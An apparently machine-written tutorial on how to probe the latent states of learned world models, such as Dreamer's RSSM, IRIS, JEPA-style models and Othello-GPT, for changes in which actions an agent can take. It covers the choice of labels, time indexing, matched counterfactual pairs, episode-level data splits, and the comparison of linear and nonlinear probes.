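# Probing world models for changes in what an agent can do

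## World models, affordances and what it means to encode a change

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will follow from an agent's actions. It computes an internal state, called the latent, from past observations and actions, then computes the next latent from the current one and a proposed action. The latent may be a vector of numbers or a set of discrete codes, and it is usually far smaller than an observation such as a camera image or game screen. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) reserves the term "world model" for systems whose latent summarises more than the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the consequences of actions. An image classifier does not qualify because nothing in it changes over time, and a video generator does not qualify if it takes no actions as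 input.

Some actions change both the scene and what the agent can do next. For example, in a small gridworld drawn as an image from above, an agent starts in a room with a key on the floor. A locked door leads to a second room, which contains a chest. The action "unlock" does nothing until the agent picks up the key. After that, it opens the door and the agent can reach the chest. A world model trained on this game may or may not encode that picking up the key has made "unlock" possible, and testing for this is harder than it looks.

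### Planning with rollouts

An agent can use its world model to predict several steps ahead. The model takes the current latent and a candidate action and predicts the next latent. It then takes that prediction and the next action as input, and repeats the process without any new observation. The resulting sequence is a rollout, and the literature also calls the process imagination. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) uses "trajectory" only for sequences from the real environment.

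*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that plans by trial and error inside its world model. It samples many candidate action sequences, rolls each one forward in the model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then samples new candidates close to the best ones and repeats. The agent follows the resulting plan only until the next observation arrives, then plans again. The later Dreamer agents use rollouts for training instead. From these imagined sequences, an actor network learns to choose actions and a critic network learns to estimate future reward. When the agent is playing, the actor picks actions without running rollouts.

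In the gridworld, a good plan is to fetch the key, unlock the door and open the chest. The planner can find this plan by search before the agent has touched the key only if "unlock" starts to work in the rollout after an imagined "pick up".

### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet also introduced the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which Dreamer kept through its third generation. The RSSM splits the latent into a deterministic memory h and a stochastic code z. With x for the observation, a for the action and t for the time step, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, give these updates:

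- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- prior: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The sign ~ means that the model samples the code from a probability distribution. The posterior latent, h together with z, draws on the current observation. The prior latent, h together with ẑ, is the model's prediction of the same moment without that observation. Rollouts contain only prior latents because the future frames are not available. Hafner and colleagues use a state with both stochastic and deterministic parts because a purely stochastic state has trouble carrying a fact reliably over many steps, and a purely deterministic one cannot represent several possible futures.

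Suppose the agent stands at the key and presses "pick up". The model updates its memory h with that action and predicts the next code from h alone. The encoder then computes the posterior after receiving the real frame, which shows no key on the floor. Because the frame shows this, the posterior can encode the pickup even if the prediction missed it. Finding the change in the posterior is therefore weak evidence that the model predicted it.

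Training pulls the two codes together by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hafner and colleagues switch this penalty off once it falls below 1 nat, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If the prior is right about everything else and gives even odds on one yes-or-no fact held in a single code, the penalty for that fact is about 0.69 nats, which is below the cut-off and so is ignored. The penalty is much larger if the prior is confidently wrong.

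### Transformer and joint-embedding models

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced IRIS, which turns each game frame into 16 discrete tokens and trains a transformer to predict the next ones. The transformer looks back over a window of past frames and actions instead of keeping a single memory vector, so the activations at any layer and token position could count as "the latent". The window also limits its memory. Dreamer 4, a transformer model introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), has a context of 9.6 seconds of Minecraft, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 seconds for the other models in the paper's comparison. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4, though inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. Earlier Minecraft models sometimes swapped the item in the player's hand, which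 is an error about available actions as well as a visual error, because the tool in hand determines what the player can mine.

Joint-embedding models learn without reconstructing images. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an encoder maps each frame oₜ to a latent, zₜ = enc(oₜ), and a predictor estimates the next latent from the current one and the action, ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ). In practice the predictor also takes a short history of earlier latents as input. Training minimises the squared distance between predicted and actual latents. The encoder could minimise this distance by mapping every frame to the same point, a failure known as collapse, so a second loss term pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution. To plan, the agent searches for actions whose predicted rollout ends near the latent of a goal image. Because the encoder processes one frame at a time, it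 can represent possession of the key only if the frame shows it in some way, and no reconstruction loss pushes it to keep a detail as small as an inventory icon.

### Affordances and the events that change them

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment makes possible for a particular creature. Water, for example, affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. They define an action's intent as the distribution over next states that the action is supposed to bring about. A state affords the action if the distance between the intended distribution and the actual one, measured from 0 to 1, is within a tolerance ε. Suppose the intent of "unlock" is an open door. Without the key, the door never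 opens, so the distance is 1 and the state does not afford unlocking at any tolerance below 1. With the key and a sticky lock that opens nine times in ten, the distance is 0.1, so the state affords unlocking if ε is at least 0.1.

A simpler version is enough for most tests. The affordance set F(s) contains the actions whose preconditions hold in state s. An affordance-changing event is a step that changes this set. *AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls it a structure-changing event and defines SC(s, a) as 1 when F(s′) ≠ F(s) and 0 otherwise, where s′ is the state that follows action a.

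On this definition, an ordinary move changes the state but not F(s), while picking up the key changes both. This contrast holds if F(s) covers only lasting preconditions, such as holding the key, and ignores where the agent stands. Read literally, though, the definition would count many ordinary steps as events. In the gridworld that Khetarpal and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent next to the left wall cannot move left, so walking up to the wall changes what it can do. "Unlock" likewise works only at the door. If position is ignored, F(s) in the key example starts as {move, pick up key}, becomes {move, unlock door} once the agent has the key, and becomes {move, open chest} once the door is open. An episode played to the end has two events, and each removes one action and adds another.

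### Four claims in one phrase

"The model encodes the change" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

In the weakest sense, a world model encodes a change if the change can be decoded from its latents. The test is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a label, here "key held" or "key not held", from the latents while the world model's own weights stay fixed. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted linear probes to IRIS and to DIAMOND, a diffusion-based model, on the Atari game Breakout. The probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, where 1 is perfect. On a randomly initialised model, the score was below zero. These results show that a probe trained on labels can decode the position, but not whether the world model's own predictions depend on it.

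A stronger claim is that the model predicts the change. One can test this by starting a rollout before the agent reaches the key, giving the model the agent's actual actions but not the frames, and comparing the predicted latents or decoded images with what happened. One can also apply a probe to the predicted latents. Measures of prediction error are relevant to this claim too. One is the MSE ratio, a ratio of mean squared errors meant to show whether the model treats event steps differently from other steps.

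A world model can predict poorly even when a probe decodes the state perfectly from its latent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* on CartPole, a task of swinging up a pole on a cart. They used the true physical state as the latent and added noise only to the transitions. Rollout accuracy and reward fell, but probes still decoded the state perfectly. The case is artificial, since a probe can hardly fail when the latent is the state it has to decode. But in their tests of trained agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could also earn high rewards with rollouts that were inaccurate after a few steps, so high reward does not establish that a model predicts accurately either.

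A model can predict recorded play accurately even if its predictions don't depend on the key. If all the training data come from a competent player who tries "unlock" only with the key in hand, "unlock" always opens the door in those data, and a network can fit them perfectly with a rule that ignores the key. Every rollout along a recorded episode will look right. A matched pair, two situations that differ only in the affordance under test, can reveal the error. Given "unlock" with the key and without it, this network predicts an open door both times. The counterfactual gap is the distance between two such predictions, with and without the condition or action that causes the event, and here it is zero. Kim makes the general point that predicting observed transitions well does not identify what would happen under other actions, unless the training includes interventions or one makes further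 assumptions.

Even if the predictions do differ, the model may not be using the information that the probe found, because the probe may read the key from one part of the latent while the predictions depend on another. To test this, one can edit the latent so that it represents "key held", changing as little else as possible, and check whether "unlock" now opens the door in the rollout. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran such a test on a model of two colliding objects. They edited its 192-dimensional hidden state once, to represent a different velocity for one object, and let the model run for 12 steps without further edits. Edits confined to four dimensions were enough to produce the intended rollout, as judged against the simulator. Edits to position failed the specificity checks.

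Zhang also shifted IRIS's hidden states along the directions the probes had found, and reported that larger shifts changed the output more (correlations of 0.96 and above). Zhang calls this method coarse. The result is weaker evidence because pushing a network's state further in almost any direction will tend to change its output more, and the measurement did not check whether the ball moved to the right place.

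### What a missed change costs

A planner whose model misses a change in what the agent can do may plan a route through a locked door, or may never fetch the key because the model doesn't predict that the door would open. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs (2026)* isolates the effect of getting the available actions wrong by giving a search algorithm a perfect world model, the simulator itself, along with affordance predictions of varying accuracy. Wrong affordance predictions still made the search fail badly, particularly when it had little compute.

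Replanning helps once the agent has the key, because the real frame then shows the key in its possession. But the agent must decide to get the key before that, and this decision depends on the rollout. Robot experiments in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) are consistent with this, though they do not test affordance changes specifically. Planning only from imagined states rarely completed a task, fresh observations after each step helped a little, and nearby subgoals helped most. With a subgoal such as "get the key", the planner does not have to predict what the key is for.

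People who inspect a system from outside may make a different mistake and credit it with knowledge its plans do not use. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained an RSSM on simulated driving and probed it for obstacles in the road. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen obstacle scene scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.85 on posterior latents, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. Without outside information about where the obstacles were, the car avoided none of them.

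The study covers a single trained model, and the probe was trained only on posterior latents, so part of the decline may come from applying it to a different kind of latent. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed mismatch would cause one drop and then level off, but a mismatch that grows with each imagined step would produce the same pattern they found. Still, an overseer who read only the posterior would have concluded that the system represented the obstacle. The planner's uncertainty measure, the disagreement among five prediction networks, would not have corrected that impression, because it scored 0.52 as an obstacle detector.

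## Choosing the label, the time step and the latent to read

A probe learns from pairs of latents and labels, and two mistakes in choosing those pairs can invalidate the result before anyone fits the probe. One is to use a label that describes something the latent could not have contained at that moment, in which case the probe will fail even if the world model is good. The other is to use a latent that contains the answer for a trivial reason, such as a frame that shows an open door, so that the probe will succeed even with a bad model.

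### Three labels for one event

A researcher who wants to know whether a model registers the key could label each step of the gridworld in three ways:

- "possible now": is "unlock" in F(sₜ)?
- "about to change": will the action that the agent takes after frame t change the affordance set, so that F(sₜ₊₁) ≠ F(sₜ)?
- "just changed": did the previous action change it, so that F(sₜ) ≠ F(sₜ₋₁)?

"About to change" is the label that Zhang and colleagues define for AGWM. Here are the three labels over part of an episode, ignoring the agent's position as before:

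| Step t | Frame t shows | Action taken next | Possible now | About to change | Just changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | agent one square from the key | move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | agent at the key | pick up | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | no key on the floor | move | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | agent nearing the door | move | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | agent at the locked door | unlock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | open door | move | 0 | 0 | 1 |

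The last two columns hold the same pattern, shifted by one row, so an off-by-one indexing error turns one label into the other.

The label "about to change" depends on an action that the agent has not yet taken when frame t arrives. For example, two copies of an episode could be identical up to and including frame 4, after which the agent picks up the key in the first copy and walks on in the second. The label is 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second, but a latent computed before the action is the same in both, so no probe can separate them.

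What a probe can learn from that latent is the agent's habits. If the latent fully identifies the state s, the best possible estimate is

P(event | latent) = Σₐ π(a | latent) · SC(s, a)

where π is the probability that the agent which collected the data takes action a. Suppose this agent wanders about and picks up the key on one in five visits to its square. The best estimate there is 0.2, so a probe that flags everything above 0.5 will miss every pickup, even if the latent encodes the key and the agent perfectly. If the agent always picks up the key when it gets there, a probe can catch every pickup just by recognising the square. One way out is to read a latent that already includes the action. Another is to use "possible now", which depends only on what has happened so far.

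The label should also be based on the actions available to the agent, not on something that usually changes with them. Zhang and colleagues compute their training labels from a vector of items and milestones that the agent has achieved or can now reach. In Forage, one of their games, the vector records which of six coloured items the agent has collected. The game has four actions, and nothing in its description indicates that collecting an item unlocks or blocks any action. A detector that does well on Forage has detected that a coloured square disappeared, which is not obviously a change in what the agent can do.

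### Where the action enters the latent

Whether a latent includes the current action depends on the model and how its steps are numbered. In DreamerV3, the agent receives frame t and then chooses aₜ. The memory hₜ includes actions only up to aₜ₋₁, so aₜ first affects hₜ₊₁. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this order in a version of DreamerV3 without an image decoder. In AGWM, a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, computes hₜ from the current code zₜ, the current action aₜ and the old memory hₜ₋₁. AGWM's hₜ therefore draws on the same inputs as DreamerV3's hₜ₊₁, which are everything up to and including the action but not the frame that follows. A probe for "about to change" can reasonably read AGWM's hₜ, but not DreamerV3's hₜ, because the latter doesn't include the current action.

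Differences in notation can hide this. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (Deng, Park and Ahn, 2023) writes the same RSSM update as DreamerV3, but with aₜ in place of aₜ₋₁, because it uses aₜ for the action that leads to frame t. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also numbers actions this way in POKEWORLD, a simulated pushing task.

| Model | Memory update | When the agent takes aₜ | First memory to include the action taken after frame t |
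|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | after frame t | hₜ₊₁ |
| AGWM | hₜ = GRU([zₜ, aₜ], hₜ₋₁) | after frame t | hₜ |
| RSSM in the 2023 notation | hₜ = GRU(hₜ₋₁, [zₜ₋₁, aₜ]) | before frame t | hₜ₊₁ |
| POKEWORLD models | hₜ = P(z and a up to step t) | before frame t | hₜ₊₁ |

For any model, you can quickly check when an action first affects the latents by changing that action in a recorded episode, recomputing the latents with the same random seed, and noting the first step at which they differ from the originals.

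Including the action can also leak the label to the probe. If the agent only presses "unlock" with the key in hand, the probe can read "possible now" from a latent that contains this press, even if the model hasn't kept track of the key. Tan and colleagues dealt with a similar leak in robot recordings where the logged action at each step was the robot's next pose. When they probed for the force 0.4 seconds ahead, they replaced the last action with the one before it.

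### Whether the observations reveal the event

A world model can't encode a pickup that its inputs never show. Zhang and colleagues tested AGWM on games that differ in how visible such changes are. In KeyDungeon, which closely resembles the gridworld here, the key disappears from the screen and the door later turns into an open doorway. In Crafter, a survival game, making a tool changes only a small inventory icon. If a probe fails on Crafter, the cause could be the model or the size of the icon.

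POKEWORLD is designed to separate these explanations. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and contact stiffness vary from episode to episode while its appearance stays the same. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, mass determines how much a given push speeds it up, and stiffness shows mainly in the peak contact force. Before testing any world model, Tan and colleagues trained an ordinary recurrent network to estimate each property from 16 steps of sensor data and actions. They scored it on new episodes by R², where 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

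On stretches with contact, the network recovered stiffness with an R² of −0.03 from the camera alone and 0.78 when it also had touch and the finger's position and velocity. With all of these sensors, it recovered drag with an R² of only 0.41, because the finger kept disturbing the object. On free glides, it recovered drag with an R² of 0.99 from the camera alone. A low probe score for drag on the contact stretches would therefore reflect the choice of time steps as much as the model.

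A probe on a world model's latent can exceed these scores. One of the world models in the same paper received only camera images and actions, and a linear probe still read stiffness from its latent at 0.43. The recurrent network probably scored lower because it received only the object's path extracted from the images, not the full images. A failed recovery test therefore suggests that the information may be missing but doesn't prove it. For the key, the equivalent test is to train a network on raw frames and actions with "possible now" as its target.

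Even if the sensors reveal a property, the latent may not keep it in a form that a probe can read. Tan and colleagues varied which sensors a model received and which it had to predict. A model that received touch but had to predict only its own future embeddings had a stiffness score of −0.01. A model that had to predict touch without receiving it scored 0.43, and one that did both scored 0.50. They also varied how much weight the touch loss gave to moments of contact. As the weight fell from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. Each weight was tested with a single training run, but the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

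Their explanation is that, with a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average outcome given what the latent contains, so a property reduces the loss only if it shifts that average. Stiffness barely changes where the object goes, so a model that predicts only the scene can reach a low loss without encoding it.

In recordings of a real robot, a probe read the current force with an R² of 0.91 from an untrained network that received force as an input. After training with force as an input but not a target, the probe could no longer read the force on new tasks (R² of −0.16). When force was also a target, the R² was 0.88.

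The key may present a similar problem. If the screen does not show what the agent is carrying, holding the key does not affect the next frame until the agent tries the door. Training the model to predict one step ahead then does little to make the latent keep information about the key before that point. Predicting further ahead may help. In POKEWORLD, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the velocity score in one setting from 0.30 to 0.64, though nobody has shown the same for affordances in these experiments.

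Adding a target can also make a property readable without improving the predictions that should depend on that property. Tan and colleagues gave one model extra targets from which the hidden properties were easy to work out. The probe score for mass rose from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push varied with mass at only 23% of the correct rate. A probe could also read drag from the same model almost perfectly on glides, but the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag, when they should have been shorter.

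### Posterior or prior, memory or code

In an RSSM, the choice of latent determines whether a probe tests prediction or perception. Suppose the agent presses "pick up" after frame 4 of the timeline. The memory h₅ and the prior code ẑ₅ are computed without frame 5, so a probe on either tests prediction, while the posterior code z₅ and the next memory, h₆, both use that frame.

If a probe can decode "possible now" from h₅, the information was there before the frame that shows the result. If it can decode the label only from z₅, the information came from that frame. If it succeeds on z₅ but fails on h₆, the encoder captured the pickup but the memory did not retain it. The memory h₅ does not depend on the new frame, but h₆ does, through z₅. A probe on h₆ therefore tests prediction only during a rollout, when ẑ₅ replaces z₅.

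Since ẑ₅ depends only on h₅, it contains no information about the pickup that h₅ lacks. That information may still be easier to read from ẑ₅, so ẑ₅ is worth probing separately. Success on h₅ does not prove that the world model represents "unlock" as possible, because h₅ combines "agent at the key" with "pick up", and a powerful probe could learn from its labels that the two together make "unlock" possible.

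The meaning of "posterior" varies between models. The RSSM posterior depends on both the memory and the current frame. In Deng and colleagues' S4WM and transformer models, the posterior code depends on the current frame alone. A probe on this code can find only what is visible in that frame, and anything remembered has to be in h.

With discrete codes, the probe can read either the sampled categories or the probabilities they are drawn from. If the prior gives the pickup a 60% chance, a single sample shows either a pickup or none, so a probe that reads samples has to learn from random draws. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use the probabilities for DreamerV3, together with h.

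In a transformer such as IRIS, the pickup might be stored at the token positions of the frame where it happened, and later layers might read it only when the agent tries the door. A probe on the newest token would then miss the pickup during the walk, even though the model still has the information. It is reasonable to try several layers and positions, choose among them on one set of episodes, and report the score on another. The second set is needed because 10 layers and 16 tokens give 160 candidates, and the best score among them will be high partly by luck.

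### Differences between latents

The label "just changed" compares two moments, so a natural input for the probe is the difference between two latents, Δz = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a joint-embedding model so that a decoder could reconstruct the agent's action from Δz alone. They then froze several models and fitted probes to predict from Δz how far things had moved.

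In Two-Room, a navigation task, the linear probe's predictions correlated with the agent's real movement at 0.992 for Delta-JEPA, 0.813 for an earlier model called PLDM and 0.765 for LeWorldModel. With a small neural network as the probe, PLDM and LeWorldModel reached 0.955 and 0.958, so their differences also contained most of the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could use. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the correlation for the block's movement was higher for LeWorldModel (0.966) than for Delta-JEPA (0.927). Training the difference to reveal the agent's action evidently doesn't make every effect of that action easier to predict from it. All of these probes predicted movement, so it remains open how well differences reveal a change in the available actions.

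One could also give the probe both latents side by side. A linear probe can still subtract one from the other, but it can also use either latent alone. If the agent always walks through a door right after opening it, a single frame of the agent standing at an open door is enough to guess "just changed".

Delta-JEPA (Zhang and colleagues) suggests that a similar shortcut affects action decoders. The model's predictor receives the action during training, so the next latent may carry traces of that action, and a decoder given both latents can read those traces instead of the transition. Training the decoder on the difference between the two latents, instead of the pair, raised planning success from 76.5% to 89.1% on Push-T but by less than one percentage point on a task with a cube. These results are consistent with the explanation, but the paper did not measure the traces directly.

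Both latents in Δz come from real frames, so the difference can show only that the encoder encoded the change. To test whether the model predicts the change, one would subtract zₜ from the predicted latent ẑₜ₊₁.

### When the prior allows two outcomes

DreamerV3 samples a code at every step of a rollout, so two rollouts with the same start and the same actions can end differently. To handle this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider started 500 rollouts from one posterior latent, replayed the recorded actions in each, and averaged the predicted latents coordinate by coordinate. They compared the average with a deterministic rollout and with the sampled rollout closest to what really happened.

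Averaging the rollouts makes sense for the tasks studied, such as swinging up a pendulum, where the true outcome is a single smooth path. It works less well for a door with a faulty lock that opens half the time. If the model has learned this correctly, the door will be open in about 250 of the 500 rollouts and closed in the rest. Their average is a point between the two that may not correspond to any real state of the game.

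How much this matters depends on the probe. For a linear probe with weights w and offset b, the score of the average latent equals the average of the separate scores:

w · mean(zᵢ) + b = mean(w · zᵢ + b)

The average score is then meaningful, although a yes-or-no cut-off still hides that the model allows both outcomes. The equation does not hold for a nonlinear probe, and the averaged latent may be unlike anything in the probe's training data. It is safer to apply the probe to each rollout and report the share in which it detects the change.

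Taking the closest of the 500 rollouts makes a model look better than it is. If the model gives the door a 1% chance of opening, the probability that at least one of 500 independent rollouts shows it open is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore treat the closest rollout as an upper bound.

### Reading the latent after a delay

An agent that picks up a key may not need it for another fifty steps. Reading the latent well after the pickup tests whether the model still has that information, but only if evidence of the pickup is no longer visible. In a gridworld drawn from above, the empty square where the key was stays visible for the rest of the episode, so a model with no memory could get "possible now" right. The test therefore requires a first-person view or a window that shows only the agent's surroundings.

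The Memory Maze benchmark shows how to measure this. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) recorded first-person walks of 1,000 steps through random mazes. They trained world models on the recordings, froze them, and fitted a probe to predict the wall layout from h and z together. They scored the probe only on the second half of each walk, because in the first half the agent has not yet visited the whole maze.

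On the smaller mazes, always guessing the average layout gives 80.8% accuracy, since most squares rarely vary. A model without memory, which encodes each frame separately, reached 84.1%, and the best RSSM reached 94.0%. The 84.1% is the right baseline for the RSSM because it measures how much of the layout the current view reveals. Memory could add at most 15.9 points to that, and the RSSM gained 9.9. On larger mazes, the RSSM reached 80.5% and the model without memory 78.7%, a gain of only 1.8 points.

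The best RSSM differed from a weaker one only in its training. Training reset the weaker model's memory every 48 steps but carried the best model's memory over from one stretch of a walk to the next. At test time both kept their memory for the full 1,000 steps, yet the weaker model scored 89.0%. So a model may fail a delayed probe because its training never required it to remember for that long.

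Deng and colleagues later repeated the test with other architectures, including the state-space models S4 and S5. Like recurrent networks, these models carry a hidden state from step to step, but they can process a whole sequence in parallel during training. In the small maze, the RSSM scored 95.0%, a transformer 86.4%, S4 88.4% and S5 98.3%.

The same paper shows that S4 remembers well despite its probe score of 88.4%. When the models had to imagine a walk back through four rooms they had already visited, S4's images had an average squared error of 44.0, compared with 219.4 for the RSSM. The probe had read the output of S4's last block, and Deng and colleagues suspect that this output mostly describes the current moment while the hidden state holds the memory. They did not probe S4's hidden state because it is typically 64 times larger. They did probe S5's smaller hidden state, which gave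 the 98.3%. Some of the gain is probably due to S5 itself, which also imagined the four rooms more accurately, with an error of 19.2. Still, S4's result is a good reason to probe more than one place before reporting that a latent lacks something.

A model with a limited window should be tested at delays both shorter and longer than the window. The transformer in this comparison kept a cache of 128 earlier steps. Increasing the cache to 512 steps cut its error in the four-room test from 224.4 to 38.4.

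The walls of a maze never change, so Memory Maze tests whether a model retains a fact, not whether it updates one. Multi Doors Keys, an environment from Deng and colleagues, comes closer to an affordance change. The agent first visits every key and door without picking anything up. It then collects the keys one at a time and tries two random doors after each. Opening a door uses up the key, so "unlock" can become possible and then impossible again. Deng and colleagues measured the error of the imagined images here rather than probing the latents. With three keys, the error was 0.04 for S4, 1.27 for the transformer and 5.16 for the RSSM. Since the game is visually simple, they take this error as a good indicator of whether a model gets the doors right.

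### Matched pairs and failed attempts

Multi Doors Keys is also useful because the agent often tries a door and fails. Many datasets contain few such attempts. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained AGWM and its baselines on recordings of expert play, and an expert has no reason to try a locked door without the key. In such data, pressing "unlock", standing at the door and holding the key all occur together, so a probe that seems to detect the key may instead be detecting the action or the agent's position.

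The remedy is to collect matched pairs of episodes in which only the affordance differs. POKEWORLD does this with two episodes that start from the same state, use the same actions and differ in only one physical property. For the key, the agent could walk to the key's square in both episodes, press "pick up" in one and "wait" in the other, and then take the same route to the door. If the key's square is out of view by then, the frames at the door are identical, and any difference between the latents must come from the earlier action.

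That difference could still reflect having pressed "pick up" rather than having a key that fits. A decoy key helps separate the two. With a red door and two keys, the agent picks up the red key in one episode and the blue key in the other. Both episodes contain a pickup, but only the red key makes the door openable. Using several door colours stops the probe from learning to predict "openable" whenever the agent picks up the red key.

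The dataset should include moments at the door both with and without the key, and in each case the agent should sometimes try the door and sometimes do something else. The attempts without the key matter most, because otherwise the agent would press "unlock" only when it could unlock the door. Researchers who control the simulator can produce these combinations by copying a saved state and changing one thing. Otherwise, a scripted agent that sometimes tries doors at random will supply them, though more slowly.

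If failed attempts are missing only from the probe's data, collecting more of them will fix the problem. But if the world model never trained on a failed attempt, a negative result may reflect its training data more than its architecture. For a related reason, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded a scripted agent instead of a trained one. They sent it to random points in the maze, with some noise in its actions, so that the data would be varied and would not favour some methods over others.

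### Splitting the data by episode

Neighbouring steps of an episode have nearly the same latent and usually the same label. If individual steps are split at random between training and test sets, almost every test step will have a close neighbour in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorising episodes. Each episode should therefore go entirely into one set. Pasukonis and colleagues used 29,000 walks for training and 1,000 for evaluation, and Tan and colleagues fitted their POKEWORLD probes on 1,600 episodes and tested them on 800 others. Both members of a matched pair should also go into the same set.

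If the same map appears in many episodes, the split should be by map, since a probe could otherwise learn where the key is on each map. Tan and colleagues went further with the robot data and held out whole tasks. The probe on the model that received force without having to predict it scored 0.14 on new episodes of familiar tasks and −0.16 on new tasks, so what little it could read did not generalize to new tasks.

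The number of episodes also limits the precision of a score. An agent that holds the key for 40 steps provides 40 labels of "possible now", but they all depend on one pickup. Error bars should therefore come from resampling episodes rather than steps. Event labels are more obviously scarce, because events make up only 5 to 15% of steps in the games that Zhang and colleagues used, and an episode of the key game contains only two events.

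## Fitting linear and nonlinear probes and scoring them on rare events

Once the labels, latents and split are chosen, a researcher can fit a probe in minutes, but interpreting its score takes more care. With the same latents, a probe can detect fewer than 1% of events or more than two thirds of them, depending on where a single cut-off is set. Because events are rare, a predictor that never detects one can still reach 99.7% accuracy.

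### The fitting procedure

A probing score is not a fact about the world model alone. In a review of the method, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the score also depends on the probe, on the data used to fit it and on the data used to train the original model. For the gridworld, a sound procedure looks like this:

1. Freeze the world model, run it over the recorded episodes, and store the latent for each step with its label, such as "possible now".
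2. Divide the episodes into training, validation and test sets.
3. Standardise each coordinate of the latent by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, using the training episodes to compute both.
4. Fit a logistic regression and a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network with one hidden layer, on the training episodes.
5. Use the validation episodes for every choice, including the size of the hidden layer, the layer of the world model to read and the cut-off for flagging an event.
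6. Score the test episodes once.

The third step, standardising, matters because probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights. A coordinate that varies only between 0 and 0.01 needs a large weight to have much influence, so without standardising, the penalty would suppress it even if it were informative.

Logistic regression turns the standardised latent z̃ into a probability p = σ(w · z̃ + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Fitting means choosing the weights w and offset b that minimise

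L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [c · yᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

over the N training steps. The label yᵢ is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and c is the positive-class weight. With c = 5, missing an event costs as much as making the same mistake on five non-events. The MLP uses the same loss but replaces w · z̃ + b with v · ReLU(Wz̃ + d) + b, where ReLU turns negative values into zero. This lets it combine coordinates in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

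### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

The best-known disagreement between a linear and a nonlinear probe comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line, which changes the legal moves available next. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of moves, not the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Othello-GPT is a world model only in a loose sense, since it predicts moves rather than observations, but the board and the player to move determine F(s).

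Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained copy of the network. The best MLP was wrong on 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained copy. They concluded that the network represented the board essentially nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the colour of the player about to move and the opponent's colour. A linear probe then got 99.6% of squares right.

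| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy, Li and colleagues | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

Simple algebra shows why the linear probe fails. Let m be +1 if a square holds my disc and −1 if it holds my opponent's, and let t be +1 if I am playing black and −1 if I am playing white. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe that reads both would compute the score αm + βt + b, which must be positive for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The two scores in each pair add up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. An MLP can compute the combination easily, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects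 that the original nonlinear probe did so. When Nanda fitted one linear probe to black's turns and another to white's, each was nearly perfect, and the two probes pointed in almost opposite directions.

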